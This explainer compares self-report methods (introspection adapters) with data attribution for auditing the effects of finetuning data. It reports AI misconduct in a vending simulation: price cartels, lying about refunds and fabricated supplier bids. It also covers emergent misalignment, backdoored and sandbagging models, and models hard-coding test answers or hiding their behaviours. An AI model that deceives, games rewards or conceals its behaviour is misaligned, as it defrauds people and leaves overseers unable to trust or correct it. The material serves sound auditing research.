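# Auditing Finetuning Data: Model Self-Description Compared with Data Attribution

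## What auditing finetuning data means and why it is hard

Finetuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. Developers use it to turn a general-purpose language model into a coding tool, a customer-service assistant or a tutor. Auditing finetuning data means finding out how the dataset changed the model, and in particular whether it had effects its makers did not intend. An auditor can ask the finetuned model what it learned, compute which training examples produced a given behaviour, or have another language model read the data, since any realistic dataset is too large for a person to read.

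### A training change that Anthropic reversed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a language model released in May 2026, briefly describes a training mistake. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI programs that try to cheat it. The company discovered that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer wants), including dishonesty, and dropped the training from Opus 4.8.

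The behaviour had appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, described the change in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The Claude models Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less of it than the other three models.

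Dropping the training seems to have hurt performance. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 ended the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the decline to the model being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 wired roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and that Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price its successor accepted. But Andon Labs also suspected a second cause, which is that Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at the highest setting and so had to compress its working memory more than twice as often. At the lower "High" setting, the gap was smaller, with Opus 4.8 ending at $5,787 and Opus 4.7 at $7,971. Some of the lost money may therefore be unrelated to the missing training.

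The same caution applies to the gain in honesty. Anthropic names a cause that it says "contributed" to the change, but doesn't explain how its staff traced it. Successive releases differ in many ways at once, so comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 is not a controlled experiment. Anthropic also announced that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. This is also an improvement in honesty, but nobody outside the company can tell whether dropping the business training contributed to it.

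The cause of dishonesty is less clear in later models. Anthropic reported that Andon Labs saw a partial regression in Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor was quoting lower prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) described Claude Opus 5 fabricating supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182. When Anthropic dropped the old training, it mentioned that it was working on new training for business skills. The dishonesty could have returned because of that new training, some other part of the data, or greater skill at a game that rewards bluffing. Each explanation calls for a different fix, so an audit needs to distinguish between them.

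### What finetuning does to a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. The simplest kind of finetuning dataset is a collection of pairs, each with a prompt and the response that the developer would like to see. In one pair the prompt might be a customer's request to return a blender after forty days, and the response a polite message that explains the thirty-day limit and offers store credit. Training nudges the weights so that each response becomes more probable after its prompt. In symbols, it lowers the loss

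L(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for a prompt and yᵢ for its response. At each step the training program works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest on a handful of pairs, and makes that change.

The formula depends only on the model's output for the prompts in the dataset, and it has no terms for politeness, honesty or return policies. But the program changes weights that the model also uses for everything else.

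Very little finetuning data can change a model's behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking datasets that do this in unexpected ways, and the datasets they built held only about 150 pairs each.

The finetuning inside that search used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, with W + BA. The matrix B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number such as 16. Only A and B are trained. If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. LoRA matters to an auditor partly because it needs only modest computing resources, so many people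 who are not large developers can finetune a model, often on data that nobody has examined closely. It also stores the whole effect of the finetuning in a small separable file, so anyone who has that file can run the model with and without it and compare the results.

Not all training that follows a model's initial training uses prompt-response pairs. Ye and colleagues call the Opus 4.7 material a "business skill dataset", but Anthropic discusses it under the heading of training environments. In an environment, the model attempts a task, often over many steps, and a scoring rule rewards or penalises the attempt. The model produces its own responses, so there may be no pre-written response to inspect, and a flaw may lie in what the scoring rule rewards. Auditing methods apply most directly to prompt-response pairs, which provide a fixed text to read or score. It is unclear how well these methods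 work on the kind of training that apparently went wrong in Opus 4.7.

### Examples, patterns and behaviours

People who talk about "bad data" can mean quite different things, and an audit that finds one of them can miss the others entirely.

A bad example is a single pair that is wrong in itself, such as one containing a false medical claim, a slur, or code with a security hole. A reviewer can judge it without knowing the rest of the dataset. Filters and spot checks work on individual pairs like this.

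A pattern is a property of many pairs. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of outdated bird names from earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues. One obsolete name is at most a small slip, and a reviewer would probably accept it. When every response uses the old name, the dataset has a consistent slant that no single pair reveals.

A behaviour is something that the finetuned model does, and an auditor can observe it only by running the model. The bird-name data produced a model that answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century. To measure such a thing Ye and colleagues write a description of the behaviour and a set of prompts, most of which do not mention it ("what year is it?" is one of theirs). A second language model, acting as a judge, scores each answer between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. They then take the average:

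E(M_D) = the mean score of model M's answers after finetuning on dataset D

They attribute the behaviour to the dataset only if this average is above the 95% confidence interval for the same model before finetuning. This comparison is needed because the model may already show the behaviour occasionally. The measurement captures the effect of training on D and does not depend on what D contains, so the behaviour need not resemble the data.

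The best-known demonstration is emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrowly bad data leads to broadly harmful behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues finetuned several models on coding tasks whose responses contained security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general prompts unrelated to programming. This broader effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

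In the control experiments, finetuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did finetuning on insecure code that the data framed as educational. A scanner for vulnerable code would flag both insecure datasets, although only one of them made the models broadly misaligned. The difference apparently came from how the response related to the request. In one dataset the assistant slipped vulnerabilities into someone's program, while in the other it supplied them for a lesson. A check on the code alone will not find this difference.

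Researchers have not settled why training generalises like this. Part of the explanation is that more than one change to the weights can fit any finite dataset. A model that has become careless about security and one that has become generally hostile to its users both fit the insecure-code data, and the loss has no term that favours the narrower change. Some researchers think that finetuning selects among characters, or personas, that the model acquired in its initial training. Ye and colleagues note that others point to ordinary learning from the data or to the geometry of the model's internal representations. None of these theories predicts side effects well enough to greatly reduce the need for audits after finetuning.

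Finetuning data can also produce good behaviour without resembling it. Anthropic has trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of the values it wants the model to have) and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. These texts looked like generic documents rather than demonstrations of an assistant doing the right thing, but they improved the models' alignment, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. An auditor who looked for the source of the improvement only among such demonstrations would have missed these texts.

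People are not good at predicting a finetuning dataset's effects by reading it. When Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict which behaviour a dataset would induce, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. An automated search had built most of these datasets to make their effects hard to predict by reading, so the result is weak evidence about the average finetuning dataset. It still suggests that a dataset can pass an expert's inspection and have a serious side effect.

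### What the methods take in and give out

The three approaches start from different materials, and this accounts for much of what each can and cannot find.

| Method | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The finetuned model's weights and a question in plain language; no training data | A sentence about what the model does or learned |
| Data attribution | The model, the training data and a query, meaning the output or trait to explain | A ranking of training examples by estimated contribution |
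| Direct reading | The training data; no finetuned model | A description of the data, or a forecast of its effects |

Self-report methods ask a finetuned model directly about its behaviour. They suit an auditor who has the model but no access to the data, which is the usual position of anyone outside the company that did the finetuning. Researchers have tried plain questions and also introspection adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained to make finetuned models describe what they have learned. A model's description of its own behaviour may be fluent but false, and a model that has learned to be dishonest is an unreliable source of information about its dishonesty.

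Data attribution works in the opposite direction, from a behaviour back to the training examples. One family of methods uses influence functions, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* presents as answering how the model's weights, and hence its outputs, would change if a given sequence were added to the training set. Another uses datamodels, which are simple functions that predict the model's output from the list of its training examples. Both need a query, so the auditor must already know which behaviour to ask about.

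Data attribution can also mislead when the query is a single test output. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), by researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI and others, it then tends to pick training examples that share the output's wording, whether or not they caused the behaviour. This would be a serious problem for emergent misalignment, where the training examples responsible contain code but the behaviour to explain is ordinary conversation.

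There may also be no small set of examples responsible for a behavior. Anthropic found in its earlier work on influence functions that a small fraction of the training data had most of the influence on an output, but that any single sequence still had little influence. If the cause is a pattern across thousands of pairs, even an accurate ranking of individual pairs can leave the auditor to work out what the top ones have in common.

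Direct reading is the only one of these methods that an auditor can use before finetuning, when a side effect is easiest to avoid. It needs no query, but the auditor must correctly guess how a model will generalise from the data. In the study by Ye and colleagues, researchers guessed only slightly better than chance.

How much an auditor should rely on any of these methods depends first on whether its answers are true. A self-report is faithful if it matches what the model does. A ranking of training examples is faithful if retraining without the top examples changes the behaviour more than retraining without the same number of randomly chosen examples. A method could meet its own standard and still be of little use to someone deciding what to delete.

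The methods also differ in how much computing and access they require. Most outsiders cannot use a method that needs the weights, the full dataset and repeated training runs, and such a method may be too slow even for the developer. Self-description and attribution could also be used together. A self-report could supply the query that attribution lacks, and attribution could supply examples to test the self-report against. How much weight to give their agreement depends on whether they tend to go wrong in the same cases.

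## The case for asking the model what it learned

Finetuning changes a model's behaviour only by changing its weights, so the weights must contain the information that produces the new behaviour. The model uses that information every time it shows the behaviour. Proponents of self-report think the same information can also affect what the model writes about itself. If they are right, an auditor can ask a finetuned model what it learned and get a true answer in plain language.

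Asking the model would work even when its training data are unpublished, which is often the case, as Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. The auditor also wouldn't need to suspect a particular behaviour first, whereas a safety test covers only behaviours that somebody thought to test for. One question that Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) put to models in *Introspection Adapters* is "Are there any unusual characteristics or peculiarities that might influence your answers?" It mentions no behaviour, so the answer could be about fire safety or Russian foreign policy even if nobody had thought of either.

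This argument could fail if the information is too tangled to recover from the weights, or if an outside tool can recover it but the model can't describe it.

There is fairly good evidence that what a model learned can be recovered from its weights, at least for LoRA. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, read LoRA updates directly, without running the model or looking at its training data. LoRA stores an update as a product of two matrices, BA, and infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same product, since (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix R. Han and colleagues therefore converted every update to a standard form before training a separate network on the results. This network could classify updates by their attributes and predict how well they would perform. But its labels and scores are very different from a model's description of itself.

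There is older evidence that models have some special access to facts about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, which suggests that the predictions didn't come from the training data alone. The predictions also shifted when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, which is what an auditor of finetuned models would want.

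### Plain questioning

The simplest approach is to ask the finetuned model what it learned, without adding anything. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models can sometimes describe behaviours they picked up in finetuning, even when the training data never described them. The results are interesting, but the method doesn't work often enough to serve as an audit.

When Shenoy and colleagues asked finetuned Qwen3 models (open models from Alibaba) about their behaviour, fewer than 10% of the answers were correct. This was true of models with 0.6 billion, 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, so increasing size alone did not help. Goel and colleagues asked models which topic they had been trained on and had an LLM judge score the answers on a five-point scale. One small Qwen3 model averaged 1.21. The average rose only to 1.38 when another model guessed the topic from its replies to twenty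 chat questions.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, asked models whether finetuning had made them safer, riskier or neither in a given area, such as cyberattacks. On average, the answers scored worse than random guesses. A model can score below chance by always giving the same reassuring answer, or by giving one that fits none of the categories, so the low scores probably don't mean that the models mistook safer for riskier and vice versa.

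Training can make the self-description worse while teaching the behaviour. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes models finetuned to avoid particular ingredients. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but the score for stating the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The models' verbal self-reports were still more accurate than a classifier that read their internal activations. The paper therefore interprets the failure as a problem with listing the constraints rather than a general loss of access to them.

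Proponents explain the other low scores in much the same way. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) suggest that a general question about a model's behaviour triggers a stock answer. Developers train assistants heavily to describe themselves as helpful and harmless, and a small finetuning run on another subject does not train them to answer differently. On this view, the model contains the information but can't yet use it to answer the question, and further training could make that possible.

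### Training a model to answer

Goel and colleagues call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. A "diff" is the difference between a model's weights before and after finetuning. The task is to correctly answer a question about how a finetuned model M′ differs from the original model M, given both models.

Training a system to describe what a model learned from finetuning requires many finetuned models whose changes someone already understands, and hardly any exist. Researchers can easily make them, though, by choosing a change first and then finetuning a model to learn it. Repeating this thousands of times gives a labelled training set.

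For their main experiment, the researchers built 4,760 finetuned models, each with its own hidden topic. One model mentioned American professional basketball in its replies if the prompt began with a particular code, and otherwise answered like any other assistant. The researchers used 4,660 of the models for training and kept 100 for testing.

They then trained one LoRA adapter, A, to work on all the training models. The loss is

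L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

where Mᵢ ⊕ A is the i-th finetuned model with the adapter added, qᵢ is the question and yᵢ is the correct answer. Only A changes during this training. The question is always "What topic were you trained on?" and the adapter is the same for every model, so neither can tell the basketball model from one with a different topic. Only the finetuned weights differ. To get the loss down, the adapter has to make the answer depend on them.

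On the 100 test models, whose topics were not in the adapter's training data, the average score rose from 1.21 to 4.76 out of 5. That was about as good as asking twenty questions with the secret code included, which an auditor could do only if they knew the code. The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger that its training didn't include, an invisible character somewhere in the prompt, with scores of 4.58 or better.

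A second experiment comes closer to the patterns that make finetuning data hard to audit. For each of 8,860 made-up news headlines, a language model wrote 100 stories that spread the headline's content over the whole text. The researchers finetuned a separate model on each set of stories and trained a new adapter to produce the headline. The finetuning data never included the headline itself, only stories that shared its content. The adapter's headlines for test models scored 4.22 on average, compared with 1.00 for plain questioning.

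But the method was narrow. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, neither much better than asking without an adapter. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but these got none of the 100 test codes right on any of the five models. Their explanation is that a model can reveal a behaviour by partly carrying it out, but would have to run its own detection mechanism backwards to find the trigger. An auditor might therefore learn that a model has an odd interest in basketball without learning what triggers it.

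The same explanation raises a doubt about the successes. A model that starts to talk about basketball whenever the conversation turns to topics will name its hidden topic correctly, even if it has nothing like a description of itself. The answer is still useful to an auditor. But this shortcut wouldn't help with a behaviour that has no characteristic subject, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, so a convincing test needs to include many kinds of behaviour.

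### How introspection adapters work

Shenoy and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, provided much of that variety. They kept the basic design of Diff Interpretation Tuning but used larger models (mainly Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters), trained the adapter on many more kinds of behaviour, and added a stage that teaches it to prefer accurate reports to invented ones. They consider the larger models the most important change.

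They first built 682 finetuned models in eight categories.

| Category | Models | An example of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Brings up tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds mistakes, but only when asked to correct spelling |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Now and then inserts an invented time of day |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Plays down the risk of fire |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who puts safety first |
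| Heuristic following | 98 | Always picks the cheapest house |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as a distraction |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Gets maths questions right only if given a password |

To make most of these models, the researchers wrote an instruction such as "play down fire risks", had a language model answer ordinary prompts with that instruction, and discarded answers that did not follow it. They then finetuned the base model on the rest. Each finetuned model also has a label, a first-person sentence that describes its behaviour.

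If the training answers stated the rule they followed, a model with the adapter could report its behaviour by repeating a sentence it had seen. The researchers therefore rewrote the heuristic models' answers to remove any mention of the rule. They also gave the backdoor models 1,000 examples in which a wrong trigger led to an ordinary reply. In the rare-quirk datasets, only 6–15% of the 10,000 examples showed the quirk.

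The next stage trains one adapter jointly across the finetuned models. At each step the program draws several models and several questions for each, attaches the adapter, and lowers the loss

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A)]

Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the finetuning that gave model i its behaviour, x is a question about that behaviour, and y is a correct description of it. E is the average over models and questions. As before, only A changes. The questions now vary, and the answer may be a habit, a rule, a role or a condition, so the adapter can't succeed by learning to give only one kind of answer.

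An adapter trained this way learns what a good report sounds like and can write one about a behaviour the model doesn't have. The last stage is meant to reduce such false reports. The researchers set aside 10% of the behaviours, collected reports from those models with the adapter attached, and had an LLM judge score each report from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the true behaviour. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

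They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from comparisons. Its loss for a preferred report y⁺ and a rejected report y⁻ is

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

where p is the probability the model now gives a report, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the accurate report gains probability relative to the inaccurate one.

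This stage improved accuracy both on behaviours like those in the training set and on quite different ones. But every model used in this stage has an unusual behaviour, and the preferred answer always comes close to naming it. The pairs include no examples where the correct answer is that nothing is unusual, and adapters do tend to report unusual behaviours in models that have none.

### What the adapters found

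The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 finetuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built to compare auditing tools. It has four models for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers only praise. For each behaviour, two models were finetuned on thousands of conversations that demonstrated it, and two on 40,000 documents describing a fictional AI that had it.

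Many of AuditBench's document-trained models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained all 56 models not to. One method trained the model to imitate answers that another model had edited to remove the confession. The other also penalised the original confessions, and it worked better. Plain questioning therefore does badly on the benchmark by design.

The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can chat with the target model and use one extra tool, then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if an LLM judge finds the true behaviour among the ten. The agent makes sixteen runs for each combination of target model and tool.

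Shenoy and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. It succeeded in 44% with the best white-box tool, which inspects the model's internal activations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat.

The six-point lead over the next-best tool may be only about one point, because the current version of the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for a tool called scaffolded text completion. With this tool, a helper model writes the openings of many texts and the target model continues them without the usual chat format. The tool scored 83–87% on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, but helped much less on models trained on demonstrations. This is a serious limitation because ordinary finetuning data demonstrates a behaviour far more often than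 it describes one.

The adapter seems to have wider coverage. With it attached, 50 of the 56 models gave a correct description at least some of the time. Only 28 of the 56 learned from documents, so at least 22 of the 50 learned from demonstrations. Being correct some of the time is a weak standard, though, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer also has to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

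AuditBench also gives a reason why plain-language reports are useful even when they are unreliable. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents could easily check a hypothesis but struggled to think of the right one. One model had learned to hard-code answers to programming tests. A white-box tool correctly showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A self-report is already a hypothesis. If the model writes that it hard-codes test cases, the agent can test that claim by giving it an impossible programming problem.

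Shenoy and colleagues also tried a harder target, a model that had learned to exploit 52 known biases in its reward model (a separate model that scores answers during training) without disclosing it. The researchers asked it 100 general questions. The model reported 2 of the 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 had not been trained directly, and the model had acquired it by generalisation. This is a good result given that the adapter was trained only on models with a single behaviour to report, although no report named the underlying aim of getting high reward scores.

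The adapters also flagged most models in a group finetuned on encoded harmful data, which a person reading the dataset could not have understood.

The result on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is more tentative. The UK AI Security Institute had trained two sandbagging models for an exercise in which ten detection methods all failed. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of the models' answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. But the answers gave the wrong circumstances for the underperformance, and the researchers had no harmless model of the same size as a control, so the adapter may have been responding to some other feature of how the institute trained the models.

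The adapters were much more accurate with larger models. On behaviours that were new to the adapter but came from familiar categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Plain questioning had not improved with size, so the gain came from the adapter.

Adding more kinds of training behaviour had a more mixed effect. Going from one category to seven raised the 14-billion-parameter model's rate on familiar categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the same model's rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories, and adding more brought no further improvement. The choice of categories also matters. Including the benign roleplay models cut the 70-billion-parameter model's rate on AuditBench's misaligned behaviours from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter towards predicting good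 behaviour.

### Is the knowledge already there?

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapters elicit an ability that models already have rather than teach a new one. If so, the method could work on behaviours very unlike those in the adapters' training set, whereas an adapter that had learned to decode particular traces in the weights would probably fail on unfamiliar kinds of trace.

The researchers' main evidence is how small an adapter can be. The full version adds rank-16 matrices to every layer of the model. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer, tested on Qwen3-14B, kept 68.9% of the full version's performance. Even adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at layer 20 made correct reports 2.38 times as common. Because that list is the same for every model and every question, it has very little room for a scheme that translates weight changes into English, so the finetuned model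 must compose most of the description itself.

The small adapters worked best in the early-middle layers and lost much of their effect when placed after the middle. This fits the idea that the adapters switch the model into a mode of describing itself, and that enough layers must follow to produce the description.

The researchers looked for the information directly in a model whose quirk was to attach a safety warning to every sentence. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into a ranked list of likely next words. When the model answered a question about itself without an adapter, words about hazards and protective gear were already prominent in the middle layers, but they faded before the final layers and did not appear in the answer. With a rank-1 adapter, they stayed prominent through the final layers. The test covered only one quirk, whose vocabulary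 is unusually easy to recognise.

In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues started with a model that already had an AuditBench behaviour, made further finetuned versions of it, and trained an adapter on these versions to report only the newly added behaviours. Because every training example had the old behaviour and no label mentioned it, the adapter might well have learned to treat it as normal. When applied to the original model, the adapter still correctly reported the old behaviour 8% of the time in one case and 10% in another, compared with zero for plain questioning. The rates were 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter.

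This evidence makes latent self-knowledge a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The small adapter scored 68.9% on tests that mostly covered the same kinds of behaviour it was trained on, so a few general adjustments may be enough to produce that score. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect in Binder and colleagues' strict sense.

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, used a much larger intervention but got much weaker results. They retrained an entire 14-billion-parameter model to describe weight changes, using more than 8,000 examples each of new facts and new behaviours. They also included empty and random changes, for which the correct response was to report nothing. Given 100 attempts at each unfamiliar change, the model produced a correct description for 16% of the behaviours and 2% of the facts. The finetuning, behaviours and grading all differ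 from those of Shenoy and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if a small intervention were enough to bring out self-knowledge, a fully retrained model should probably have done better.

### Side effects that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately implanted a behaviour in the model, and the adapters could have learned to recognise signs of this implanting. An auditor of ordinary finetuning data is looking for behaviours that nobody intended.

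Yoshida and colleagues tested this on 213 finetuned models that other people had shared publicly on Hugging Face. They ran 1,523 safety prompts through each model and its original version to measure whether finetuning had made harmful answers more or less common. They used these measurements as labels, so the adapters had to report changes that may have been accidental. They also designed a "delta-aware" adapter, which receives the original model's activations and the change due to finetuning as separate inputs, whereas a standard adapter receives the two mixed together.

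The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "riskier" or "unchanged" for Qwen3-14B models that it had not trained on.

| Method | Safety categories used in training | New safety categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questioning | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| Always giving the commonest training label | 64.6% | 48.4% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 66.4% | 45.0% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% |
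| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% |

Trained self-report does far better than plain questioning here, but that comparison overstates how well it works. The standard adapter scored only seven points higher than always giving the most common answer, and on new categories it scored slightly lower. A simple classifier did nearly as well as the adapter, but it can't explain its answers. When the researchers asked for written reports of 200–300 words, both adapters beat plain questioning in every setting.

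Kutsyk and Zieliński targeted cases in which the behaviour doesn't resemble the data. Their method uses the audited model's finetuning data and trains a new adapter for each model. It averages the difference between the model's activations on the finetuning prompts and on ordinary prompts, and uses the result as a rough marker of what the model learned. The adapter keeps that marker active while the model answers questions about itself. Another term in the loss stops the model from performing the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French when it should report that it switches to French.

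Across eight finetuned models, at least one of the method's five answers was correct for 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues. The method can't work without data, but it may show an auditor something that the data doesn't contain. One model was trained only on trivia questions with false answers, and under some system prompts it then gave false answers to direct questions of any kind. An LLM judge found that 420 of the model's 500 reports described this general habit rather than just repeating the trivia. However, across the three models tested for such generalisation, independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had called general.

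Kutsyk and Zieliński also checked whether the reports simply reflected the dataset. They took a model that was learning to answer in French after a secret marker and trained an adapter at five points during its finetuning. The dataset was the same throughout. At the first two points, the model had barely learned the behaviour, and at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once it had mostly learned to switch to French, more than half of the questions did.

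## The case for tracing behaviour back to training examples

A model may correctly report that it switches to French after a secret marker, but the developer still doesn't know which of several thousand training examples to remove. Proponents of data attribution argue that the effect of training data on a behaviour has a definite meaning, which is how the behaviour would change if someone removed the data and retrained the model. Attribution methods estimate that change for every example and rank the examples by it, giving an auditor a list to read, correct or delete.

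*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought one such method from statistics into deep learning and showed it working well in a small case. Koh and Liang trained a simple model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, which left 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then made wrong predictions about many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang scored every training record for its influence on one of the wrong predictions, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential record.

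Proponents also hope to learn why a language model behaves as it does. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* examines an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The researchers took results like these as evidence that such answers come from imitating similar scenes rather than from sophisticated planning. But they searched only a fraction of the initial training data and traced nothing to the assistant's finetuning.

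### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining. The auditor trains a model on the whole dataset S and measures the behaviour, then removes one example z, trains again from the same starting point and measures again. The effect of z is

f(θ(S)) − f(θ(S without z))

where θ(S) stands for the weights that training on S produces and f for the measurement, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Scoring a dataset of n examples takes n + 1 training runs. That is 151 runs for one of the 150-pair datasets that Ye and colleagues built, but 100,001 for a dataset of 100,000 pairs.

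The answer is also less definite than proponents suggest, because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data can differ in the order of the examples and in the starting values of any new weights, and this may well change behaviour more than one example among thousands does. Measuring the effect of single examples carefully therefore takes a lot of work. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the examples. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order, which cancelled out much of the randomness.

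Leave-one-out retraining can therefore reliably measure only an average over many training runs. An auditor usually has one finetuned model to explain, and the average may not describe that model exactly.

### The influence formula

Influence functions avoid the retraining needed to measure the effect of removing an example. They calculate how the trained model would change if the example's weight in the loss changed very slightly.

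Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss, J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), where L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on example zᵢ. Giving one example z a little extra weight ε changes the quantity to minimise to J(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the new minimum, θ(ε), the slope is zero in every direction:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

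H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An auditor cares about the behaviour f more than about the weights, so the last step is to multiply by the gradient of f:

I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the formula predicts that removal changes f by −I(z)/n. A positive score means the example promotes the behaviour.

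The query gradient, ∇f(θ*), is the direction of weight change that would strengthen the behaviour fastest. The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ*), shows how training on the example z would change the weights. It tends to be large for examples the model still predicts badly and close to zero for those it already predicts with confidence.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring how much the other training points resist a change to the weights. Where the loss curves steeply, a small change would make many other examples less probable, so a pull in that direction moves the weights only a little. In a flat direction, the same pull moves them much further. When Koh and Liang left this factor out for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular 7. When they included it, many of those 7s turned out to make the model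 worse at recognising it.

A model with one weight shows how the formula works and where it goes wrong. The data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ* is 4. The Hessian is 1, and the training gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. If the behaviour is the estimate θ* itself, the query gradient is 1 and the influence of the 10 is 6. Removing the 10 should change the estimate by −6/5, from 4 to 2.8. The true mean of the remaining numbers is 2.5, so the formula underestimates the change.

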